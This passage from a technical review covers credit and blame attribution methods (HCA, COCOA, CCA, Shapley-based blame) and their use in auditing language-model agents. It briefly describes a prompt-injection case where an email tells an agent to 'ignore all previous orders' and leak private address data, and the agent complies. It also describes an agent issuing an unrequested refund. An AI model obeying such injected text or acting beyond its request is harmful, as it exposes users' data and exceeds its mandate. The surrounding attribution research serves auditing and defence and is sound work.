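Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this in a chain of states with a goal at the end. In each state, the agent could move along the chain or jump straight to the goal, and each step cost 1. With five states, HCA was faster than an ordinary policy-gradient method at learning to jump. The two methods' estimates of the advantage of jumping differed most clearly when the policy rarely jumped. Even 1,000 episodes then contained too few jumps for the ordinary method to estimate that advantage well, but HCA could also learn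 about jumping from episodes in which the agent took the long way.

A second version of HCA conditions on the whole return G instead of a later state, and credits the action taken with (1 − π/h)G. This requires that every action could have led to every possible return. The key task violates that condition because an agent without the key can never earn a return of 1. Leaving the key then gets 0 credit instead of −0.25, so the average update at the first step is in the right direction but half as large as it should be.

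### COCOA and the problem of revealing states

A later state can reveal too much about earlier actions. Suppose the agent in the task with two keys picks up each key with probability 0.5, and the state of the final room includes the keys it is carrying. That state then shows which keys the agent picked up. In an episode where it picked up both, h is 1 for each, and HCA gives each key a credit of 1, the same as if both had been necessary.

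Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *Would I Have Gotten That Reward?*. Their method, COCOA, conditions on the rewarding outcome u instead of the whole state:

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1$$

An action's credit for a reward is w times that reward. The outcome u can be the reward itself or a learned description of the rewarding object, as long as it determines the reward. The agent again learns a classifier, but this one predicts the action from the state and the outcome.

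Three quarters of the episodes with two available keys earn the reward, and the agent has the first key in two thirds of those. The ratio for the first key is therefore (2/3)/0.5, or 4/3, and its credit is 1/3. Once the agent has the first key, the second doesn't affect the reward, so its credit is 0.

| Credits in an episode with both actions | Key and door both needed | Either key is enough |
|---|---|---|
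| Effect of changing one action | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| HCA, if the final state includes the keys | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| COCOA | 1 and 1 | 0.33 and 0 |

COCOA gives the first key some credit because the agent might not have picked up the second. Like an advantage, this credit does not hold the agent's later actions fixed.

Both methods give the first key the correct average credit, 0.25. HCA gives it 1 in successful episodes where the agent took it and −1 in those where the agent took only the second key. COCOA gives it 1/3 in every successful episode. Because COCOA's credit varies less, an agent can learn from fewer episodes, even though neither method's credits sum to the return.

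Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a track where the agent could pick up a key at the start, collect small distracting rewards on the way and open a door to a treasure at the end. The task was small enough to calculate the exact policy gradient, and COCOA's estimates of it had lower bias and variance than HCA's. COCOA also learned to fetch the key more reliably when the door was far away.

### Taking luck out of the baseline

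Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use hindsight differently. A common policy-gradient method credits an action with the return that followed minus the value of the state, which serves as a baseline. Their method, CCA, adds information Φ from later in the episode to the baseline:

$$\text{credit}_t=G_t-V(X_t,\Phi_t)$$

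In the paper's example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate, Megan, is very good. An ordinary baseline predicts the result for an average teammate, so all of Alice's mistakes get credit for the win. If the baseline also uses information Φ that includes how good Megan turned out to be, it already predicts a win, and Alice's actions get credit close to zero.

For this to work, Φ must not reveal anything about the action beyond what the state already shows. Megan's skill meets this condition because it doesn't depend on what Alice does. When the condition holds, the baseline has the same average for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that including Φ in the baseline can't increase the average squared difference between return and baseline.

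Including the lottery ticket in Φ would violate this condition in the two-door game from the previous section. Suppose the agent always presses the right button behind the skill door, so the skill door earns 1 and the lottery earns 0.5 on average. The baseline is then 1 with a winning ticket, 0 with a losing one, and 1 with no ticket, because having no ticket means the agent chose the skill door. Since the baseline always equals the return, every credit is zero and the agent never learns that the skill door is better.

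Mesnard and colleagues discuss choosing Φ by hand, deriving it from a model of the environment, or training a network to extract it from the episode, with a penalty for any information Φ contains about the action. They tested the learned version in a game with a key in one room, apples in a second and a locked door in a third. When the value of the apples varied randomly, the agent learned to fetch the key much more reliably with CCA than with ordinary policy gradients, because hindsight helped separate the apples' value from the effect of the key.

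CCA's credits don't sum to the return either. In the task where the agent needs both the key and the door, CCA has no luck to remove after the agent's choices. The key gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the door gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1.25. The key's credit includes the benefit of the agent's later decision to use it, and the door's credit counts that benefit again.

### How well hindsight works in practice

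The main difficulty is learning the hindsight probabilities, which depend on the agent's policy and so change throughout training. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found that HCA's classifier could not keep up with these changes. When he replaced it with exact probabilities, HCA clearly beat ordinary policy-gradient training on all his tasks, so the formula was not the problem. Giving the classifier the current policy as a starting point helped, but extra training on episodes from a different policy could make it worse. Schubert also added irrelevant variables to the states, and HCA learned better when it was set to ignore them. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also addresses the difficulty of estimating the hindsight ratio.

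HCA, CCA and COCOA were among the methods that failed on the longer locks in Li and colleagues' experiments. This is weak evidence for the efficiency axiom, because the Shapley-based method that succeeded also relied on reruns, and its estimated shares need not sum correctly in a single episode.

Like SHARP in the previous section, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses removal effects to train teams of agents. When a "Thinker" advises a "Solver", the Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus what the Solver earns alone. The Solver's solo attempt doesn't depend on the Thinker's current advice, so it is a valid baseline for the same reason that Megan's skill is.

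### Blame that rises when an agent improves

A sum rule seems to matter more for blame than for training, because we may not want to blame people for more harm than they caused. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that this requirement can conflict with rewarding improvement.

They study agents who share one return. Let J be the expected return, and let π^b be the policies the agents actually follow. The payoff of a coalition S is how much its members could gain by choosing their best joint policies while everyone else carried on as before:

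$$\Delta_S=\max_{\pi_S}J(\pi_S,\pi^b_{-S})-J(\pi^b)$$

When S includes everyone, this is the team's total shortfall, and efficiency requires the agents' blame to sum to it. Symmetry has its usual meaning, and their invariance axiom is the null-player axiom. They add performance monotonicity, which says that an agent's blame must not rise if it switches to a policy with an equal or higher return while the other agents keep their policies.

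No method can satisfy all four. In their proof, two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2 once, and earn a joint reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

First suppose both choose 0. The shortfall is 2, and either agent alone could remove it by choosing 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets a blame of 1.

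Now agent 1 switches to action 1. The reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer improve the reward on its own, and adds nothing to what agent 1 could achieve. By invariance, agent 2 gets no blame, so by efficiency agent 1 gets the entire 1.1. Doing better has raised agent 1's blame from 1 to 1.1, which violates performance monotonicity.

The conflict arises because agent 1's new choice improves the result but also takes away agent 2's chance to fix it. The total blame falls, but agent 1 now bears all of it. The same happens if we replace 0.9 with any smaller positive number.

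An alternative is to blame each agent for how much the return could have improved if it alone had changed its policy. This always satisfies performance monotonicity, because the best return an agent could achieve doesn't depend on its current policy, so a better policy can only reduce its blame. But in the first case, this method gives each agent a blame of 2, so the total blame is 4 when the shortfall is 2.

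Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. They call an agent pivotal if it adds something to at least one coalition. For each coalition, the method divides Δ_S equally among its pivotal members. It then averages these amounts over all non-empty coalitions:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta_S}{\text{number of pivotal agents in }S}$$

This applies to pivotal agents, and all others get zero. The total never exceeds the shortfall but often falls below it.

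| Method | Both choose 0: blame of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 switches to 1: blame of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Change one agent | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Average participation | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 |

Average participation guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies to changes that leave the same agents pivotal. In this example, agent 2 stops being pivotal, and agent 1's blame falls only because the improvement is large enough. If the table had 0.1 in place of 0.9, agent 1's blame would rise from 1 to 1.27.

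### Two experiments on blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a grid with penalties for entering dangerous squares. One agent steered, and a second could override it for a small cost. The second agent planned its interventions using a model of the first, and the researchers varied how accurate this model was. The second agent performed best when the model was exactly right. The single-change method and average participation also gave it the least blame at that point, but under the Shapley value it could have reduced its blame by using a wrong model.

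Another experiment shows what the alternatives lose. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, repeatedly choose between two levels of a graph, and all always choose the upper one. They earn 1 per step if the agents on the lower level have enough total weight, and lose 1 otherwise. The required weight is set to 1, 7, 9 or 10, which takes at least one, two, three or four agents. Every coalition can therefore fix either the whole shortfall or none of it, so we can calculate the total blame as a fraction of the shortfall. The table includes the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's added payoff equally over all coalitions rather than over the orders in which agents can join.

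| Agents needed | Change one agent | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

When any one of the four agents could fix the problem alone, the single-change method assigns each of them full blame, and when they need to cooperate to fix it, the method assigns no blame at all. Average participation avoids both extremes, but when all four agents are needed it assigns only a fifteenth of the shortfall in total, so it would do very little to discourage bad coordination.

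Efficiency becomes harder to defend when we have to estimate the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that Shapley values based on a single best estimate were typically too high, and more so as uncertainty grew. To ensure that no agent gets more than its true Shapley blame, we can give each one the lowest blame consistent with any plausible set of policies. The total is then usually less than efficiency requires, but that seems acceptable if it avoids blaming an agent for something it may not have done.

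*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the sum, dividing responsibility so that it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. The total is the probability of a bad outcome minus the lowest probability the agents could have achieved together. In one example, a self-driving car approaching a junction brings about the outcome with certainty but could have reduced its probability to 0.2, so the car is responsible for 0.8. Requiring the shares to add up to this total leaves no responsibility unassigned, but if coalitions' contributions have the same form as in the proof above, an agent's share can still rise when the agent improves.

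### From agents to time steps

The players in the impossibility proof are agents, but the argument also applies to a single agent's decisions if we treat each time step as a player. Step 1 replaces agent 1 and step 2 replaces agent 2, with the same rewards. If the policy at step 2 chooses action 0 whatever happened before, each coalition's payoff is the same as in the proof, so the blame for step 1 still rises from 1 to 1.1 when its choice improves.

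This works only if we can change the decision rule at one step without changing the rule at the other. That is easy if the policy is a table with separate entries for each step, but not if one neural network makes both decisions. The rule at step 2 must also be poor, because if it responded to action 0 with action 2, there would be no shortfall to blame on anyone. The players are rules with an expected return, not the actions in one recorded episode. To apply the result to a recording, we must specify how later actions and chance events respond when the episode is rerun with a change.

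The result matters for training because someone might use each step's blame as its penalty. In this example, that penalty would make action 0 look better than action 1, although action 0 earns less. Penalising step 1 with the total blame would avoid the problem, since the total is 2 for action 0 and 1.1 for action 1. Li and colleagues' proof that Shapley shares preserve the optimal policy also relies on the total.

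### Dividing the effect of one decision

We can also start from one counterfactual effect and divide it up. The sum rule then has a clear purpose, because the total is the answer to a specific question. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach for teams that act over many steps.

In their main example, a clinician and an AI system together treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, there is an estimated 82% chance that the patient's treatment would have succeeded. Part of this effect comes directly from the change in the patient's condition, and part from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards.

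To separate the two, let Y₀ be the recorded outcome and Y₁ the expected outcome after the alternative action. Let Y_A be the expected outcome if the original action stays, but everyone later acts as they would have after the alternative. Then

$$Y_1-Y_0=(Y_A-Y_0)+(Y_1-Y_A)$$

The term Y_A − Y₀ is the effect through the agents, and Y₁ − Y_A is the effect through the patient's state. In the sepsis case, they account for 45.6% and 54.4% of the total effect.

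The sum is exact because Y_A cancels, but how the total is divided depends on changing the agents' responses first. We could instead change the patient's state first and keep everyone's later actions as recorded. Combining the state's effect measured this way with Y_A − Y₀ need not give the right total, and it did not in one of the paper's experiments.

Shapley values then divide the agents' part of the effect among the individual agents. For each coalition S, the agents in S act as they would have after the alternative action, while the others repeat their recorded actions. In the example, this attributes 26.5% of the whole effect to the AI's later responses and 19.1% to the clinician's. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted how the AI would respond should get only 73.5% of the blame for the decision. They get this figure by subtracting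 the AI's share from the total, which makes sense only if the shares add up to the total.

The researchers examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have prevented a failed treatment. The separate effects of the clinician and the AI, added together, differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley values always summed to it.

Shares can add up to the total even when an influential agent gets none. In another experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that delivered objects. When the researchers made one of them pick up a different object, the language model sent it to a different destination. The language model still got a share of zero, because its instructions affect the reward only through the agents' movements, and the method sets those movements directly. All the credit went to the agent that carried out the new instruction, much as credit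 for a cue can go to a memory.

For the part of the effect that passes through states, the researchers use a different rule. A state's score depends on how much uncertainty about the effect disappears once we know the chance events at that step, including those in the agents' choices:

$$\psi_k=\frac{\text{reduction in variance at step }k}{\text{total variance}}\times\text{effect through states}$$

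The reductions follow time order and sum to the total variance, so the scores sum to the effect through states. If there is no uncertainty to begin with, the method gives every state a score of zero and the sum rule fails.

These scores add up, but they don't measure how much of the effect passed through each state. A state that always transmits the effect in the same way gets zero, because it leaves nothing uncertain. In the sepsis example, nearly all the credit goes to the state at step 13, because knowing the patient's condition at that point would remove nearly all the uncertainty. A doctor could use this to decide which part of the prediction to check most carefully, but it doesn't show that steps 11 and 12 were medically unimportant.

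### Importance scores for states and paths

Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, give up the sum rule for states altogether. For a given policy, a state's importance is the fraction of successful runs that pass through it:

$$\text{imp}(s)=\frac{P(\text{visit }s\text{ and then reach the target})}{P(\text{reach the target})}$$

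The starting state and the target each score 1, so the scores sum to at least 2 if the two are different. The scores of all states sum to the average number of different states on a successful run, not the probability of success. A path's importance is the fraction of successful runs that begin by following it. Paths of the same length from the start are alternatives, so their importances sum to 1 under a fixed policy if no state ever repeats and no run reaches the target in fewer steps.

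When no policy is fixed, Kobialka and colleagues report a state's lowest and highest scores across all policies that have some chance of success. This range distinguishes the two cases at the start of this section. If there is only one key, the state of having it scores 1 under every such policy. If either of two keys will work, the state of having the first key can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the policy. In a small grid with a key, a door and a river of lava, three squares are indispensable and score 1, the lava squares score 0, and most of the others are optional.

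A state can score high without making success more likely. In the corridor task, every successful run passes through the blank corridor, so the corridor states score 1 even though their frames are null players. HCA avoids this by dividing by how often the agent takes an action anyway.

Calculating the full range can be slow. Each state needs two calculations, one for each end. For one set of loan applications, a calculation took about 27 minutes on average, and 66 of 258 reached the one-hour limit. Considering only policies with the highest possible chance of success reduced the average to 0.02 seconds, but the range then no longer covers people who apply in less effective ways.

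The loan results also show how easily readers could mistake these scores for causes. The states that Kobialka and colleagues list as indispensable include creating an application and accepting an offer, but every loan requires these steps. They list very long calls about incomplete information as detrimental. Such calls may put applicants off, or the bank may make them when an application is already likely to fail. In the second case, shortening the calls would not lead to more loans.

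## Attributing the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually chooses each action based on a long text record. The record starts with the developer's instructions and a user's request, then alternates between what the agent writes, such as reasoning and tool calls, and what it receives, such as search results, emails and stored notes. The model processes this text each time it acts, so something from forty steps ago is still part of its input as long as the record fits in its context window. This removes much of the difficulty with hidden memory states. Repetition is the bigger problem here, because a single fact may appear in an email, in the agent's reasoning about the email and in the tool call that follows.

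*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an action that needs explaining. A customer asks for an update on a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund. Nobody requested it, though the customer may be pleased and the log shows no error. The agent had read a stored note that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

### Scoring each step by likelihood

Their method splits the record into components, each of which is one message, thought, tool call or tool result. It reveals them to the model one at a time, and after each it measures the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took:

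$$\psi_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i),\qquad g_i=\psi_i-\psi_{i-1}$$

The gain g_i is the score of component C_i. A language model assigns a probability to any given text, so this takes one pass through the model per component and no sampling. If C_m is the last component before the action, the gains add up to

$$\sum_{i=2}^{m}g_i=\psi_m-\psi_1$$

because every value in between cancels. The total is the logarithm of the factor by which everything after the first component raised the action's probability. Efficiency therefore holds exactly, with the first component alone as the starting point. Linearity and the null-player axiom hold too, but symmetry does not, because the components join only in time order. The first component gets no score, since nothing comes before it. If that component contains the developer's instructions, the method can't credit a rule in them, however decisive it was.

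Suppose a user asks where tomorrow's meeting is. The agent opens an email that gives the room as 204, then a stored note with the same information, and answers "Room 204". Suppose the probability of that answer is 0.01 given the request alone and 0.9 given the request plus the email, the note or both. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −4.61 and −0.11.

| Method | Email | Note | Sum |
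|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step gain | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Removing one component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The email gets all the credit because the agent opened it first. If the agent copied the note from the email, the scores are a good account of where the information came from. If the note and the email are independent, the scores only reflect the order in which the agent opened them. Someone who wanted to keep the room number private might delete the email because of these scores, and the agent would still give out the number.

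When two components are both necessary, their order affects attribution less if contributions are measured in log-probability rather than probability. Suppose two messages each contain half of a four-digit door code. The agent's chance of typing the right code is 1 in 10,000 with neither message, 1 in 100 with one and close to 1 with both. The earlier message adds 0.0099 to the probability and the later one about 0.99, but each adds about 4.6 to the log-probability in either order.

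Each step in the calculation uses a record that the agent really had, so the method avoids the impossible mixtures that other removal rules can produce. But it measures how likely the agent would be to take the final action immediately, when it might normally look something up first. For example, an agent rarely issues a refund before fetching the order, so the fetched order may get credit for the refund regardless of what it contains.

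Within the components that gain most, Qian, Wang and colleagues score single sentences by adding two numbers. One is the fall in log-probability when they remove sentence s, and the other is the log-probability given s alone minus that given the whole text. The whole text cancels out of the sum, which leaves

$$\text{score}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid\text{everything except }s)$$

These scores don't add up to a fixed total. But if we treat a sentence and the rest of the text as two players, the sentence's Shapley value is half its score plus a constant that is the same for every sentence. The scores therefore rank sentences in the same order as a two-player Shapley calculation, like the one TimeSHAP uses for its block of old events.

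The researchers tested the method on eight runs they built with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, an email contained an instruction to ignore all previous orders and send private address data to an outsider, and the agent complied. The email had the highest gain, and the malicious instruction had the highest score within it. Five people marked the sentences they thought responsible in each case, and only sentences that all five chose counted as correct. The top-ranked sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% when the researchers scored sentences only by removing them. These figures match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be just two cases. The test covers only the ranking of sentences, and the paper offers case studies for the step-by-step gains.

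### Testing the scores against labelled causes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the gains on a much larger set of 1,351 runs from three existing collections. Each run ends in an action that serves the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal, and a label names one earlier component as its primary cause. They compared step-by-step gains with the effect of removing one component from the full record. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first:

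| Action to explain | Step-by-step gain | Removing one component |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Removal probably does badly on ordinary tasks because of repetition. The user's request comes early and the agent keeps restating it, so deleting the original changes little, as with the email and the note. In the 292 ordinary cases where other components separated the cause from the action, removal ranked the cause first 12.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the gains. Both methods were always right in the other 117 cases, but those cases typically had just two candidates.

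The poor result for gains on refusals is more surprising. When the labelled cause came immediately before the refusal, removal ranked it first in 94.6% of cases, but gains did so in only 18.0%. One possible reason is that a conversation's opening messages indicate its language, format and kind of speaker. They would then raise the probability of almost any later reply, so gains would rank them first whatever the reply was about.

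For some unsafe actions, the labels also list the components through which an attack spread and those the agent used to carry out the action. In all three collections, removal recovered more of the components used to carry out the action than the gains did. The gains were better at tracing the attack's spread in two of the three, which fits their bias towards early components.

A single list of scores is also limited because people can ask different questions about the same action. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, the rule that permitted this may come from the developer's instructions and the reservation number from the user. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 such questions, each with one labelled source.

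Their own method changes the payoff to suit the question, much as we earlier replaced the probability of turning right with the difference between right and left. It compares the real action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as going ahead without that reservation number. It then measures how sensitive the model's preference between the two is to each word in the record, and gives more weight to words related to the question. The result is a ranking with no sum rule. On 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1, three small models that did the scoring ranked the labelled source first this often:

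| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step gain | 25.9% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Removing one component | 45.2% | 32.5% | 34.3% |
| Question-specific method | 37.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% |

With Granite, the gains ranked the right source first for one question out of 1,041, but in the top three for 42%. This again suggests that the opening messages usually ranked first. The comparison also puts both older methods at a disadvantage, because they don't take the question as input and so must give the same ranking for every question about an action.

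The new method's ranking of sources depends on the question. In 40 runs, the researchers replaced the original question with one about a different aspect of the same action. They gave a ranking 1 point if the source for the original question came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average score fell from 0.671 to 0.355 after the swap. It was 0.695 when they scored the same rankings on the source for the new question.

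A complete system that combines the three small models picked the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the record directly. But on questions about where a value came from, the system was right 36.5% of the time and Claude 67.7%. In about three quarters of these errors, the system chose a later mention of the right information. In one case, it chose step 17, where the agent reused a postcode that had first appeared in a tool result at step 12. For this kind of question, the first appearance should get all the credit, and giving equal shares for equal contributions would be a mistake.

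The benchmarks' labels are judgments, made largely by language models. Chen and colleagues used models to write the labels and to review them, with some human checking. For the question benchmark, GPT-5.6 proposed labels and people reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 examples they both checked. For 17.6% of examples in the whole benchmark, however, at least one reviewer flagged another source as also plausible.

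It is also unclear whether the labels identify what influenced the agent. On a smaller set of actions by the open model Qwen3.5-9B, some other models were better than Qwen3.5-9B itself at finding the labelled sources, although they were less likely to choose the same actions. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues take this as support for using small models as stand-ins. It also suggests that the labels mark the text that a careful reader would say supports an action. The researchers say that they trace an action's basis in the visible record, not its causes inside the model.

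Both benchmarks check only whether the right components rank high. Doubling every score or adding 10 to each would not change the results, so neither benchmark tests a sum rule.

### Reading the record and rerunning it

A developer can also look for errors without scores, through trace-based diagnosis. A reader, often another language model, goes through the log of a run and marks where the agent went wrong. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that agents need this kind of explanation because attribution can't reliably locate failures in a run of many steps.

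The researchers had GPT-5 read 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent without knowing which had succeeded. It checked each run for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task. Losing track was the clearest sign of failure. GPT-5 flagged it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The researchers then fitted a simple model that predicts success from the six flags and computed SHAP values for that model. Acting against the user's intent ranked first by SHAP value, and losing track ranked second.

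This experiment doesn't really test attribution on an agent, because the players are GPT-5's verdicts rather than parts of the agent's record. The SHAP values explain how a small formula uses those verdicts. They can't identify a faulty step because the formula's inputs don't include the agent's steps. The paper also has no independently labelled faults to check the trace-based diagnoses against.

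The samples are also small. The percentages imply 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper lists 22 and 28. GPT-5 flagged only 16 runs for losing track. In a second test, on web tasks, only two of 33 runs succeeded. The paper calls choosing the wrong tool a "hard blocker" there because neither successful run was flagged for it.

Language models reading the log of a failed run have often missed the step that was labelled as faulty. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues report results from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. On the automatically generated runs, three methods that had GPT-4o read the log found the exact step in 13.5% to 16.6% of cases, while random guessing found it in 19.1%. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

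Even an accurate reader can mistake something that accompanies failure for its cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a large set of attacks on agents. The harmful content arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the same was true of 84.6% of the test tasks, so the first figure alone doesn't show that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which doesn't show a difference in either direction.

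They propose a stricter standard for anyone who says that an agent failed because of something in its history. The investigator should stop the run at a chosen step, save the agent's environment, change only the suspect part of the history and let the agent continue. They cite an experiment in which moving a false claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning into a message from a user or tool made the model correct it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Reading the original transcript could not have revealed this effect. The result also means that two components with identical text may not be interchangeable players, because the model's response can depend on who appears to have written them.

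An agent's error may have changed its environment as well as its history. If the agent deleted a file at step 3, editing the deletion out of the history will leave the agent looking for a file that no longer exists. To measure the whole effect of the deletion, we have to either restart the run from before step 3 or restore the file as well as edit the history.

Restoring a saved state may also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include how far the run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, and adding this removed every difference. The error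 never changed the final scores. In a Shapley calculation, however, v(all players) could come from a different run than the one being explained, and checking efficiency would not reveal the error.

### Exact sums from random outputs

A language model can also write something different when it is rerun. As discussed earlier, Shapley shares can fail to add up to the total if a coalition's payoff is computed from a new output each time it is used. Naudot and colleagues compare four schemes for attributing a model's answer to the parts of its prompt. In the table, n is the number of parts and w is the number of neighbouring parts in a window that slides along the prompt.

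| Scheme | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Approximate number of outputs | For n = 10, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh output each time | No | Yes | Yes | n × 2ⁿ | 10,240 |
| Shapley, one stored output per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |
| Shapley within a sliding window | No | No | Yes | (n − w + 1) × 2ʷ | 64 |
| Removing one part at a time | No | Yes | Yes | n + 1 | 11 |

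Storing outputs satisfies all the axioms with a tenth of the computation needed to draw fresh ones, but the axioms then describe the stored numbers, which may not describe the model. Suppose a model ignores a note and answers yes or no at random, and the payoff is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the stored answers are "yes" with the note and "no" without it, the note gets a share of 1. The null-player axiom still holds, because the note is not a null player in the stored table.

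Fresh outputs have the same weakness. Naudot and colleagues point out that symmetry and the null-player axiom then apply only if the measured payoffs happen to match for every coalition. In this example the payoffs differ half of the time, and the useless note then gets 1 or −1.

Averaging 100 answers for each coalition reduces the standard deviation of the note's share from 0.71 to 0.07. Two separate averages for the same coalition will still differ slightly, so averaging alone doesn't restore efficiency. Storing one average per coalition restores it, but takes 100 times as many outputs as storing a single answer.

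The sliding window saves the most computation among the Shapley schemes, but it works poorly for agents because everything outside the window stays in the prompt. If the same fact appears in parts 1 and 5 and the window covers three parts, one copy is always present when the method removes the other. Neither copy then gets any credit, even if the answer depends entirely on that fact.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats the steps of a failed run as the players. The payoff v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the agent repeats its recorded actions at the steps in S and chooses again at the others. Shah deliberately avoids reusing stored payoffs across different joining orders because this would "report false confidence" by concealing how much the estimates vary between fresh reruns. However, reusing one average payoff per coalition keeps the sum of the attributions exact,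 and we can still calculate the uncertainty from the individual reruns behind each average.

Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step run in which the outcome is bad only if both of the first two steps go wrong. The total to divide was 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they summed to 0.909.

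A simpler method in the same paper has the agent choose again from one step onwards. In this example, choosing again from the first step would reduce the probability of a bad outcome by 0.91, and choosing again from the second would reduce it by 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61 because they overlap: choosing again from the first step also changes the second. Shah uses them to find the last step at which a new choice could still have prevented the bad outcome. This helps in deciding where to put a safety check, but it singles out the second step even though both were equally necessary. All of the numerical tests used artificial runs like this one, so they show that the calculation works but provide little evidence of how well it explains real failures.

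### Tools, modules and instructions

The case for Shapley values is strongest for parts of an agent that a developer can switch on and off. A developer can give an agent a calculator, a search engine, both or neither, and each choice produces an agent that could exist. All the tools are available from the start, so no coalition puts an effect before its cause.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computes Shapley values for the tools of an agent that runs on GPT-4o mini. The payoff for a set of tools is how similar the agent's answer with those tools is to its answer with all of them. In one test, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player, to three useful ones. The tool that each question called for got an average share of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools, and ranked first for six of seven questions. In another test, removing the top-ranked tool lowered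 the similarity by 0.67, and removing the lowest-ranked one lowered it by 0.05.

These were easy cases, such as a calculator for arithmetic, and a list of the tools the agent had called might have given the same answers. The payoff measures how much the agent's answer changes, not how good it is. If a faulty calculator leads the agent to a wrong answer, removing it changes that answer, so the calculator gets a high share. If the payoff were correctness, its share would be negative. The method also samples a fixed fraction of all coalitions, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of tools. Sampling half of them takes about 130 runs for eight tools but over 500,000 for 20.

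Some parts of an agent can't be left out, because the agent would stop working. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace them instead. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on mistakes. An "absent" module runs on a small model, Llama 3 8B, and a "present" one runs on the model under test. They run all 16 combinations, so they don't have to estimate the shares from a sample of coalitions.

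The modules' shares sum to the gain in success rate from upgrading the whole agent. A share of zero for planning means that the new model's planning adds nothing over the small model's, but planning may still be important.

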